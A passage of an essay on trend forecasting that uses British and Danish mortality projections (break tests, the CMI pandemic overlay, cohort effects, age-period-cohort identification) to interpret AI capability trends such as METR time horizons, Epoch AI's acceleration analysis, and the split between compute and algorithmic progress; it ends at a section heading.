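Suppose mortality has been falling by 2% a year, and then one year it is 10% above the trend. That year's figure would look the same whether the rise was a temporary shock or a change of level. If it is a temporary shock and the excess halves each year, mortality will be only 0.3% above the old trend five years later. After a change of level, it will still be 10% above the old trend, although it will be falling by 2% a year again.

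A change of slope, by contrast, shows up gradually. If yearly improvement drops from 2% to 1%, mortality is only about 1% above the old trend after one year, too little to notice. After ten years the gap is about 10%, and it keeps growing.

A random walk with drift continues from the latest value at the old slope, so it treats every surprise as a change of level. This is wrong for an epidemic and for a lasting slowdown.

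### A break test step by step

One common test for a change of slope compares a straight line with a bent one. Given 20 yearly values of a log death rate, the forecaster first fits a straight line and adds up the squared distances between the line and the data, which might total 0.40. The forecaster then fits a line with a bend in year 3, another with a bend in year 4, and so on, and keeps the one with the smallest sum. This might be the line with a bend in year 12, with a sum of 0.25.

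A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the forecaster needs a penalty for its extra flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) supplies one:

BIC = n log(S/n) + p log n

where n is the number of values, S is the sum of squared distances and p is the number of fitted parameters. The straight line has two parameters, a level and a slope. The bent line has four, because it adds a second slope and the date of the bend. The straight line scores −72.2 and the bent line −75.7. Lower is better, so the test favours a break. Had the bend reduced the sum only to 0.30, its score would have been −72.0 and the straight line would have won narrowly.

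The test can find breaks that aren't there. If you search through many dates, you will often find one where chance produced a bend, and counting the date as a single parameter only roughly corrects for this.

It can also miss real breaks, especially recent ones. Suppose that yearly values scatter around the trend by about 2% and that improvement slows from 2% a year to 1%. With four years of data on the new trend, the standard error of the new slope is about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the change itself. It takes about six years for the standard error to fall to half the size of the change. If shocks accumulate, as in a random walk, it takes 16 years, and forecasters have to publish in the meantime.

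METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's capability index has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, which is a break of this kind with only about a year of data after it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR puts Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't narrow that range by repeating the analysis, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

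### England and Wales after 2011

British actuaries faced a change of slope and then a shock within ten years. Age-adjusted mortality in England and Wales fell steadily until 2011 and more slowly from 2011 to 2019. In 2020 the pandemic raised it back to its 2008 level.

Many British pension schemes and insurers base their mortality forecasts on a model from the Continuous Mortality Investigation (CMI), a company owned by the actuaries' professional body. The CMI introduced the model in 2009 and updates it about once a year, naming each version after the last year of data in it. Users must supply their own assumption about long-term mortality improvement.

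For people aged 65 at the start of 2025, cohort life expectancy is about 20 months lower in CMI_2024 than in CMI_2009, according to CMI (2025). For the fund of 10,000 pensioners described earlier, 20 months is worth about $330 million. The drop in life expectancy reflects changes in method as well as new data, so it doesn't measure the effect of the slowdown alone.

Life expectancy projections made in 2011 turned out too high, after decades in which projections had been too low. A forecaster who expected the next error to be in the same direction as the past ones would have been wrong. A break test would not have helped much at first either, because with the invented figures above, a slowdown that began in 2011 would have been distinguishable from noise only around 2017, three years before the pandemic made the data much harder to interpret.

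### From zero weights to an overlay

Pandemic years can distort both the slope of a mortality forecast and its starting point. Suppose underlying mortality falls by 1% a year from an index value of 100 in 2019, and the pandemic adds 12% in 2020, then half the previous year's percentage in each later year. Observed mortality from 2020 to 2024 is then 110.9, 103.9, 99.9, 97.5 and 95.8. A line fitted to these five values falls by about 3.5% a year, more than three times the underlying rate. A forecast that starts from the 2020 value and applies the correct 1% decline gives 106.5 for 2024, which is 11% too high.

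The CMI first responded to the pandemic by giving no weight to data for the worst years, 2020 and 2021, in the versions from CMI_2020 to CMI_2023. It gave partial weight to 2022 and 2023. The projections stayed smooth, but the model did not describe how mortality changed during the pandemic. With partial weights, the model also still treats some of the remaining excess mortality as part of the trend.

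CMI_2024 gives every year full weight and splits mortality into two parts:

log mortality = underlying trend + overlay

The overlay represents the pandemic's effect. In the standard version, it starts in 2020 and halves every year. The model estimates the overlay's size from the data, but the halving is an assumption.

That assumption suits Britain better than some other countries. In the United States, excess mortality was about as high in 2021 as in 2020 (CMI, 2025). When the CMI fitted the standard overlay to American men, the model matched 2021 poorly and produced underlying mortality that rose in 2021 and then fell again. An overlay that stayed level for two years before halving gave a better fit and a more plausible underlying trend. The CMI has since let users set the overlay's shape.

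The new version raised life expectancy at 65 by about three months for men and two weeks for women compared with CMI_2023. The CMI attributes the increase to another change, which lets trends differ more between ages. In 2024 mortality reached record lows at pensioner ages, but at younger working ages it was still above its 2014 to 2023 average. To capture such differences, the new model has five terms for change over time, according to the CMI's technical summary (CMI (2025)).

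CMI_2025 uses the same method as its predecessor, with another year of data. Mortality in 2025 was 2% lower than in 2024 and the lowest on record. CMI (2026) reports that life expectancy at 65 rose by a further eight weeks for men and six for women.

Mortality in 2024 was the lowest on record but still higher than the CMI's model had projected before the pandemic, so a record low does not mean that mortality is back on its old trend. The overlay cannot show how much of that gap is permanent, because it is designed to fade to zero. Any permanent part will end up in the underlying trend.

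### OpenAI's compute trend

Forecasters of training compute also had data for only a short period, which may have included a change in level. *AI and Compute* (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, examined the largest training runs since 2012 and estimated the 3.4-month doubling time mentioned earlier, which is more than elevenfold growth a year.

Later estimates of the growth rate were much lower. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that compute had doubled roughly every six months since about 2010, or grown fourfold a year. Over four years, forecasts using this rate and the earlier one differ by a factor of about 70.

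Sevilla and colleagues also identified a group of very large models, starting in late 2015, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of the time. A jump like this can make a trend look steeper than it is. Suppose compute doubles every ten months for six years but also jumps thirtyfold once. It then grows about as much in total as if it had doubled every six months with no jump. Anyone who extends the six-month rate for another six years is in effect predicting a second thirtyfold jump.

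This may explain part of OpenAI's high figure, though the two studies also used different samples of models. In any case, elevenfold annual growth could not have lasted long without enormous budgets. The price of computing falls too slowly to offset it, so companies would have had to increase their spending on a single training run severalfold every year.

### METR's doubling times

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, gives three doubling times for the same series of time horizons: 196.5 days over the whole period from 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The newest model in the series, Claude Opus 4.5, was released in late November 2025 and had a horizon of 320 minutes. The table extrapolates that horizon 361 days ahead, to 20 November 2026.

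| Fitting window | Doubling time (days) | Doublings in 361 days | Forecast horizon (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 | 1.8 | 19 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 | 2.8 | 36 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 | 4.1 | 90 |

The choice of window alone makes the highest forecast almost five times the lowest. The starting value adds nearly as much uncertainty. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which gives forecasts of 19 to 82 hours with the middle doubling time. Over two years, the choice of window would make the highest forecast 22 times the lowest, while the spread from the starting value would still be about fourfold.

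In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. This was a compromise between the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and a possibly faster recent trend. By March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December if anyone could still measure it. The 88.6-day doubling time gives about 124 hours for 31 December.

On 20 November, METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours, which is between the forecasts from the two longer windows and far below the 90 hours from the shortest. METR measured these horizons on a new set of tasks, so the result may not show that using more years gives better forecasts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If a new 20-hour task is harder for an AI than an old one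 that takes people just as long, the AI's horizon will be shorter on the new set even though its ability is the same.

Judging by METR's figures, the two task sets don't seem to give matching horizons. Going from 320 minutes to 27 hours in 361 days implies a doubling every 154 days. But Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, in the November update. At that rate, 320 minutes would have grown to 52 hours. The new set may give lower horizons than the old one, Opus 4.5 may have started below 320 minutes, or growth may have been uneven. To tell these explanations apart, METR would need to run the same AIs on both sets.

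The old tasks alone could not have settled the matter, because all three forecasts are above 16 hours and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above that length are unreliable on the January suite. Actuaries do not have this problem, since they can wait for the deaths of 2026 and count them in the same way as those of 2025.

### Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

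The shortest window is right only if something lasting changed around 2024. METR noticed a possible acceleration in its first paper, but the change looked larger after it revised its tasks, so part of the apparent speed-up could come from the revision.

By January 2026 METR had added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and changed 53 others. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had valid human times for only five of the 31. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising those for newer ones makes the trend line steeper.

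We can estimate the size of this effect from two AIs measured on both suites. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 5.4 to 289 minutes on the old tasks and from 3.5 to 320 minutes on the new ones. That implies a doubling time of 172 days on the old tasks and 151 on the new ones, for the same two AIs. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend.

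However, the acceleration was already present on the old suite, so the new tasks did not create it. The doubling time there was 196 days for the whole series, 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The confidence intervals for the first two estimates overlap widely (162 to 223 days and 129 to 211 days), so the evidence for a change depends mostly on the latest models.

Errors in the human times for tasks are a less likely explanation. If every recorded time were double the true value, every horizon would double and the slope would stay the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis that allowed for uncertainty in the human times, though individual horizons changed by up to a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that would affect the slope. METR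 may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish them faster.

Some modelling choices do affect new models more than old ones. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' time horizons by making the fitted success curves too shallow. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, had a smaller effect on older models, and tended to raise the horizons of weak models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that other reasonable curves would lower recent horizons by up to 35%. If only Opus 4.5's horizon fell by that much, the doubling time since the first GPT-4 would lengthen from 151 days to 167, which would weaken the acceleration but not remove it.

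The flat region that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes may also explain part of the fast growth between 2023 and early 2025, because the leading AIs were passing through it then and horizons lengthen easily there. It can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the flat region in February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes on the new suite, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling about every 113 days, still faster than the average since 2023.

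Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the change in four series: Epoch's capability index, the logarithm of METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from a coding benchmark called WeirdML. Epoch's researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and scored them on later data, a different method from the break test described above. They repeated this process, adding one observation to the early part each time, and ranked the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. They then left out observations to see whether the ranking changed.

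Three of the four series showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two separate lines described the data best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast, so both the level and the slope appear to have changed at the break. Several other upward-bending curves fit almost as well, and Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely. The researchers also already knew that reasoning models had been a turning point, which makes the two-line description look somewhat better in the test than it should.

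The fourth series, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives an AI only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on these conditions in training. But the series had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect anything but a large break.

Agreement between the three series would be more convincing if they were independent. All three draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train AIs by rewarding correct ones. Lewis objects to Epoch's index because researchers introduced many new tests of coding and multi-step reasoning just as reasoning models appeared. A similar objection applies to METR's revised suite. In both cases, a change in the tests could have steepened the line at about the time AI itself changed. Epoch AI used METR's revised data, so its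 analysis does not remove that problem.

The acceleration on checkable tasks still looks real to me because it appears on both METR's old tasks and its new ones. How far it extends to other work is much less certain. In METR's November tests, AIs designed new evaluations for METR's staff to judge, and according to Newsroom America, the staff found none of them useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated time horizons with measures of real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long at 80% success. That is mainly a difference in level, which need not affect the slope, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

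Even a real change of slope may be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, the training by reward that produced reasoning models, and that this expansion must slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of their compute. AI would then improve at something like its old rate, but from a higher level. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months, which was still METR's figure in November 2026, so the predicted slowdown had not yet appeared in the data.

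## Separating cohort effects from changes over time

AI progress seems to have sped up in 2024, when reasoning models first appeared. The cause may have been something that affected all AI development at the time, or it may have been specific to the new models. Demographers have to make the same distinction when the trend in mortality changes. A period effect, such as that of a pandemic, changes mortality at many ages in the same calendar years. A cohort effect applies to people born in the same years and stays with them as they age. A forecaster who confuses the two will apply the change to the wrong people and misjudge how long it lasts.

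### The generation born around 1931

Around 2000, the British actuary Richard Willets pointed out that death rates were falling faster for people born between about 1925 and 1945 than for the generations before and after them. *Mortality Projections in the United Kingdom* (Gallop, 2008) shows this pattern in its figures for men in England and Wales.

| Period | Adult age group with the fastest improvement | Yearly improvement in that group (%) | Yearly improvement at all ages (%) | Middle birth year of the group |
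|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–1981 | 40–44 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1933 |
| 1981–1991 | 55–59 | 3.1 | 1.8 | 1928 |
| 1991–2004 | 65–69 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 1930 |

The fastest improvement in mortality moved from men in their early forties to men in their late sixties, but each time it was among men born around 1930.

A pension fund's forecast depends on whether it attributes the 3.5% in the last row to age or to birth year. If the 3.5% is specific to ages 65 to 69, everyone who reaches those ages will benefit. If it is specific to people born in those years, it will follow them to ages 75 to 79 within a decade, and the fund will pay its existing pensioners for longer than it planned.

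The CMI adopted the second reading in December 2002. Its interim cohort projections added extra improvement for this generation to the existing tables. In the three versions, the extra improvement ran out by 2010, 2020 or 2040. No one could tell from the data which date was right, so each pension scheme and insurer had to choose one.

The government's forecasters changed their minds about whether the generation's advantage would last. In the official projections that started from 2004, it disappeared by 2029, but in the next set, which started from 2006, it continued. That later set had death rates falling from 2031 onwards by 1.0% a year for most people and by 2.5% a year for people born in 1931. Gallop explains that the advantage showed no sign of shrinking, and that similar advantages in other countries seemed to persist into the oldest ages.

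### Proposed causes and the sceptics' case

Smoking is one likely cause. Mortality improvement compares people with those who were the same age a year earlier, and so were born a year before them. A generation can therefore show rapid improvement simply because earlier generations had high death rates. Research that Gallop cites found that smoking doubled death rates in middle and old age among British men born between 1900 and 1909, and tripled them among men born around 1920. If men born in the 1930s smoked less or gave up sooner, their death rates would fall steeply by comparison.

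Willets thought smoking might be a major reason for the gains of people born in the 1930s. Falling heart disease seemed more important for those born in the early 1940s, perhaps because they spent their early lives in or around the war. Other proposed causes include wartime and post-war diets, less competition for resources among people born when birth rates were low, and the education and health services that Britain introduced in the late 1940s.

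Another possible explanation is that medical research shifted from the diseases of children and young adults to those of older people at about the pace this generation aged. That would be a period effect, but because it would move up the age range by one year each year, it would look just like a cohort effect in a table of death rates. There is some evidence against this from Japan, where death rates improved fastest for people born around 1910. If medical advances common to all rich countries were the cause, the birth years with the fastest improvement should be more similar across countries.

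Michael Murphy, a demographer at the London School of Economics, argued in *Reexamining the Dominance of Birth Cohort Effects on Mortality* (2010) that researchers had exaggerated the importance of cohorts, and that how they presented the data influenced what they saw. Gallop, whose colleagues had built the cohort pattern into the official projections, also accepts that period effects may explain part of the pattern and that smoothing the death rates affects how it appears.

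### Danish women

By contrast, women's life expectancy almost stopped rising in Denmark in the 1980s and early 1990s, while it kept rising in most comparable countries. Bohk and Rau trace the stall mainly to women born roughly between the two world wars, whose death rates stagnated or rose.

Rune Lindahl-Jacobsen and colleagues tested this in *Rise, stagnation, and rise of Danish women's life expectancy* (2016). Between 1975 and 2000, Danish women's life expectancy had fallen as much as 3.5 years behind that of Swedish women. When the researchers recalculated it using Swedish survival rates for women born between 1915 and 1945, the gap stayed small and roughly constant. This is weaker evidence for a cohort effect than it looks, because the swap would have narrowed the gap whatever the cause. In 1995 those women were between 50 and 80, so the swap replaced Danish rates with Swedish ones at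 many of the ages that matter most to life expectancy.

Smoking data provide more independent support. In a second study from 2016, Lindahl-Jacobsen and other colleagues estimated how many deaths smoking had caused among women aged 50 to 85. When they removed those deaths, much of the stall and much of the gap with Sweden disappeared. Danish life expectancy began to rise again as later generations replaced the interwar ones.

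A simple example shows why a forecaster would have mistaken this for a break in the trend. Suppose death rates at every age fall by 1.5% from one birth year to the next, except that women born from 1915 to 1930 show no improvement and those born from 1930 to 1945 improve by 3% per birth year, which brings them back to the old trend. Women's death rate at age 60 is then flat from 1975 to 1990. A break test run in 1990 finds a change of slope in 1975, supported by 15 years of data. But the rate falls by 37% over the next 15 years, so a forecast that extended the flat line is 58% too high by 2005.

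Looking at several ages separately avoids this error. In the example, the death rate at 60 is flat from 1975 to 1990, and the rate at 75 is flat 15 years later, from 1990 to 2005. A period effect would have flattened both in the same years. Life expectancy combines all ages in one number, so it hides the difference.

### Why the data cannot divide a straight trend

Modellers would like to estimate age, period and cohort effects together. The simplest model that does so is

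log m(x,t) = a(x) + k(t) + g(t − x)

where a(x) is the age term, k(t) the period term and g(t − x) the cohort term. A birth year is the calendar year minus age, so the third term depends on the same two numbers as the first two.

For any number s, we can add sx to the age term, subtract st from the period term, and add s(t − x) to the cohort term. These changes sum to sx − st + s(t − x) = 0, so every fitted death rate stays the same.

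For instance, the log death rate might rise by 0.10 with each year of age and fall by 0.02 with each calendar year, with no cohort effect. Setting s to −0.02 describes the same table with a log rate that rises by 0.08 with each year of age and falls by 0.02 with each later birth year, with no calendar-year effect. More data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two descriptions, because both would fit it equally well.

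The two versions can still produce different forecasts. Suppose the table covers ages 50 to 90 and ends in 2025, so the youngest people in it were born in 1975. A forecaster extends the period trend but assumes that everyone born later will resemble the 1975 cohort. The forecast death rate at 65 then falls by 55% between 2025 and 2065 with the first version, but by 26% with the second, because the second attributes all the improvement to new cohorts and the forecaster assumes none after 1975.

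Adding a straight line to a curve doesn't change its curvature, so a bend, unlike a slope, can't be moved between the age, period and cohort terms. If period effects are the same at every age, the data can therefore show that people born around 1931 improved faster than those born just before or after. They cannot show whether cohorts or calendar years account for the general decline in mortality. The British dispute was about both questions, so death rates alone can settle only part of it.

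### Constraints on the model

In 2006 Arthur Renshaw and Steven Haberman added a cohort term to the Lee-Carter model:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t) + c(x)g(t − x)

Here c(x) is the strength of the cohort effect at age x. They made each set of coefficients add up to 1 and fixed the level of the indices, much as Lee and Carter had. When b(x) and c(x) vary with age, moving a slope between the terms worsens the fit, but the difference may be so small that the data hardly favour one way of dividing the slope over another. Andrew Cairns and colleagues later found that the model's estimates were not robust to changes in the years of data used.

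Many modellers also require the cohort term to have no straight-line trend, which assigns the whole steady decline to the period term. This makes the model easier to fit, but the resulting chart of period effects cannot show whether calendar years caused the decline.

Because the constraints are arbitrary, Nielsen and Nielsen (2010), in *Identification and forecasting in the Lee-Carter model*, look for forecasting rules that give the same death rates under any of them. In an age-period-cohort model, such a rule must extend a straight line at the same slope, as a random walk with drift does. The forecaster who held later cohorts at the 1975 value did not meet this requirement, which is why the two equivalent versions gave different answers.

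Even the original Lee-Carter model can fail this test, because the level of its index is arbitrary. If the last value is −0.5 and the forecasting rule multiplies it by 0.9, the next value is −0.45. Another analyst could add 10 to the whole index and adjust the age term to compensate. The same rule would then turn 9.5 into 8.55, which is −1.45 on the original scale. Adding an estimated constant to the rule solves the problem.

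A forecast that passes the test may still be wrong. The official British projections of 2006 had the rate of mortality improvement slow down by birth year for people born before 1960 and by calendar year for everyone younger. Both the slowdown and the choice between birth years and calendar years were judgements.

### Cohorts that exist only in the data

Some cohort effects come from errors in population estimates. A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the population, but Britain counts its population only once every ten years, and statisticians estimate the figures in between. In *Phantoms never die* (2016), Andrew Cairns, David Blake, Kevin Dowd and Amy Kessler trace errors in these estimates to uneven births in years such as 1919, when births were few at first and then surged as soldiers returned.

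An example with invented numbers shows how the error arises. A census on 1 April 1991 counts 168,000 people aged 71 and 196,000 aged 70, and statisticians need the number aged 71 on 1 July. They assume that birthdays fall evenly over the year, so that a quarter of each group has a birthday in those three months. Their estimate is three quarters of 168,000 plus a quarter of 196,000, or 175,000. But the people who turn 72 in those months were born in the spring of 1919, when there were few births, and those who turn 71 were born during the baby boom of 1920. If 30,000 people leave the group and 52,000 join it, the true figure is 190,000, and the death rate calculated from the estimate is nearly 9% too high.

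Later estimates start from this one and subtract each year's deaths, so the error follows the group as it ages and looks like poor health in that generation. An overcount grows relative to the group, because people who exist only in the estimates never appear among the deaths. An extra 1,000 people is an overcount of 5% when the group has 20,000 real people, but 20% when only 5,000 are left.

Cairns and colleagues attributed errors of more than 9% in the estimated size of some birth cohorts in England and Wales to uneven patterns of births. These errors noticeably affected mortality forecasts and annuity values. Errors in a few birth years can't by themselves explain the broad band of fast mortality improvement among people born around 1931, but they give forecasters a reason to check the population figures before looking for a cause in people's lives.

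### What could count as a cohort in AI

The closest thing to a birth cohort in AI is a group of models that share a base model, which is the model produced by the initial text-prediction stage of training. Developers can release several products from one base model by training it further in different ways. As Anthropic's chief science officer points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), the base model's loss measures only the text-prediction stage.

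oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports figures from that article for several models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, numbered 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly the same base loss, as they would if they shared a base. On Anthropic's capability index they scored 130, 133 and 140. The figures for OpenAI's models are more varied.

| Model | Base loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
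| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 had almost the same base loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher. Later training therefore mattered more than the better base in this comparison, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 may also have differed in their later training. A forecaster who knew only the base model's generation would have missed most of o3's gain.

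New base models can also produce what looks like a break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own code. The logarithmic loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Reinforcement learning cannot explain this change, because the measurement excludes it. A single better generation of base models could explain it, in which case the decline would slow again once that generation was complete. If developers have instead found a way to improve every new base model faster, the steep decline will continue. The Danish example shows how alike these two cases can look while one is still under way.

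Another possible cohort is a family of models trained at different sizes with one recipe. These models share a scaling law, so they share a slope as well as a level. The family resembles a generation with its own rate of ageing.

Reasoning models form a broader generation. Epoch AI's analysis put them on a separate, steeper trend line, which suggests a cohort effect. But Epoch AI notes that the division isn't clean, because several changes arrived within the same few months. Developers used more reinforcement learning, let models write out their reasoning, and gave them more computing power to answer each question. They also moved their best efforts to reasoning models, so other models may have improved more slowly partly because they got less attention.

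Demographers can follow one cohort through many ages, for example by measuring the death rate of people born in 1931 at 60, 70 and 80. AI forecasters can't do this with a released model, because its score on a fixed test stays the same apart from measurement error, and its developer soon replaces it. In any one year, a country also contains people from about a hundred birth years, whereas most leading AI models released in a given month belong to one or two generations. AI forecasters therefore can't use the method that worked for Danish women, which was to check whether the stall reached older ages later. They can only compare models released at the same time that were built on different base models or trained differently.

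### Dividing progress between compute and methods

AI has its own version of the identification problem. Models improve because developers use more compute and because they find better methods, and both have grown together. Let a model's score on a capability index be

score = p log C + q t

where C is its training compute, t is its release date in years, p is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute (the logarithm has base 10), and q is the yearly gain from better methods. If log C grows by g a year, then along the trend

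score = constant + (pg + q) t

The data determine only the sum pg + q. A larger p fits equally well if q is reduced by g times the increase. As with mortality, the split between pg and q matters only once the old trend changes, which here means once compute grows at a different rate.

In mortality the problem is arithmetic, because a person's birth year always equals the calendar year minus their age. In AI, compute and date are linked only by developers' habits, so a model that departs from those habits helps separate the two effects. Suppose a developer releases two models in the same month, built with the same methods, and the one trained with ten times the compute scores 0.40 higher. Then p is 0.40. If scores rise 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues found, and compute grows fourfold a year (so g is 0.60), compute contributes 0.24 units a year and methods contribute 0.31.

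Such pairs can make the estimate of p too low. Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which makes the small model perform better than it would with its own compute alone. This narrows the gap between the two models, so some of the gains from compute are wrongly attributed to methods.

Controlled experiments avoid this difficulty. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each of several years from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations. Because loss on different datasets isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were nearly independent, so together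 they cut the compute needed about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

That experiment covers only the first stage of training, and its models were tiny by current standards. Patel and Han expect that careful data selection may matter less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text too. They also think the main value of better recipes was to make very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small runs cannot measure.

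Many methods help more at larger scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a new architecture that saves only a tenth of the compute in a run of 10^20 operations but three quarters in a run of 10^25. In that case p and q are not separate constants. Part of the gain requires both the new method and the extra compute, so the credit each one gets depends on the scale at which the gain is measured.

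### Current estimates

Estimates of the gain from better methods vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a confidence interval from 2 to 22 months. That is a gain of about 2.8-fold a year, and the paper attributes the larger share of progress to growth in compute. Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold yearly gain mentioned earlier. The table shows what each figure would imply if compute had grown fourfold a year and capability by 0.55 units.

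| Yearly efficiency gain from better methods | Compute's share of progress (%) | Capability gain over three years if compute keeps growing fourfold | The same if compute growth falls to twofold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.65 | 0.83 |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 68 | 1.65 | 1.09 |
| 2.8-fold (*Algorithmic progress in language models*) | 57 | 1.65 | 1.18 |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 44 | 1.65 | 1.29 |

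The table shows how little these estimates disagree while the trend holds and how far they diverge when compute growth slows. It can't show which is best, because they come from different years and scales. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that compute depends on chip factories, data centres and power grids, which take years to build, while better methods face far fewer limits.

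Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports similar remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that compute tracks the advance of the frontier less closely than outsiders expect.

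Outside researchers had little information. Ritchie says that their estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that they have none for half the models, including nearly every leading model of the past year. Some revised their figures after Anthropic's announcement. Vladimir Nesov cut an estimate of the hardware behind the Claude Opus 4 models from about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to about 25,000, in a discussion that backslashN (2026) started in *backslashN's Shortform*.

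The effect on a forecast depends on whether the overestimates grew over time. If every figure was three times too high, log C still rose at the same rate and the division between compute and methods doesn't change. But if the newest models had the largest errors, compute grew more slowly than estimated. With p at 0.40 and true growth of twofold a year instead of fourfold, compute contributed only 0.12 units a year and methods 0.43, which raises the implied efficiency gain from sixfold a year to about twelvefold. An error in the estimate for one base model also carries over to every product built on it, much as a miscount of the people born in 1919 affected that cohort's figures throughout their lives.

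Compute also affects the methods themselves, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, applies this to METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has sped up and that AI caused 80% of the change. Tadepalli uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

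where labour includes work done by AI. If a company expands both by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the speed-up and compute for 45%. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to buy more compute for their experiments, and that AI's share falls below half once the calculation includes this. The exponents are assumptions, and the company's own choices make labour and compute rise together, so Anthropic's past record alone would not be enough to estimate them.

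## Measuring the uncertainty of the fitted trend

The slope of any fitted trend is an estimate with its own error. A prediction interval that ignores this error is too narrow, by more the further ahead the forecast extends.

This is parameter uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a model's estimated numbers, assuming its form is correct. Uncertainty about which form is correct is model uncertainty, and measuring it requires other methods.

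### What the original intervals included

Lee and Carter forecast American mortality from 1989 to 2065. Apart from the influenza year of 1918, they found that their mortality index behaved like a random walk with a drift of −0.365 a year and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.652. For people aged 30 to 34 in 2065, they forecast a death rate of 0.18 per 1,000, with a 95% range from 0.09 to 0.36.

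In *Modeling and Forecasting U.S. Mortality*, a comment printed with Lee and Carter's article, Alho (1992) argued that their intervals may be too narrow. Lee and Carter had given 1918 its own term in the model, so the influenza epidemic didn't affect the estimated size of the shocks. They reported that including it would have widened the index's 2065 interval by 57%. Alho didn't expect influenza to do the same damage again, but thought that a war or an environmental catastrophe might. Alho found the exclusion hard to defend because the intervals made no allowance for errors in the model itself. The intervals for life expectancy also left out some of the error terms.

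Lee and Carter, replying to their critics, gave a practical reason for putting the uncertainty into a single index. Life expectancy depends on death rates at many ages. A forecaster who extrapolated each age group separately would need to know how the errors for every pair of groups are correlated, and with their 23 age groups there are 253 pairs. When one index drives the death rates at all ages, the forecaster can calculate the interval for life expectancy from that one series.

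Lee and Carter also fitted a separate regression line to each age group. For people aged 30 to 34, this gave a range of 0.16 to 0.31 per 1,000, about half as wide as the range from their own method. Their method was more cautious because it used a random walk, which, unlike a regression, treats every shock as permanent. They noted that neither range reflected parameter uncertainty.

### Error in the drift

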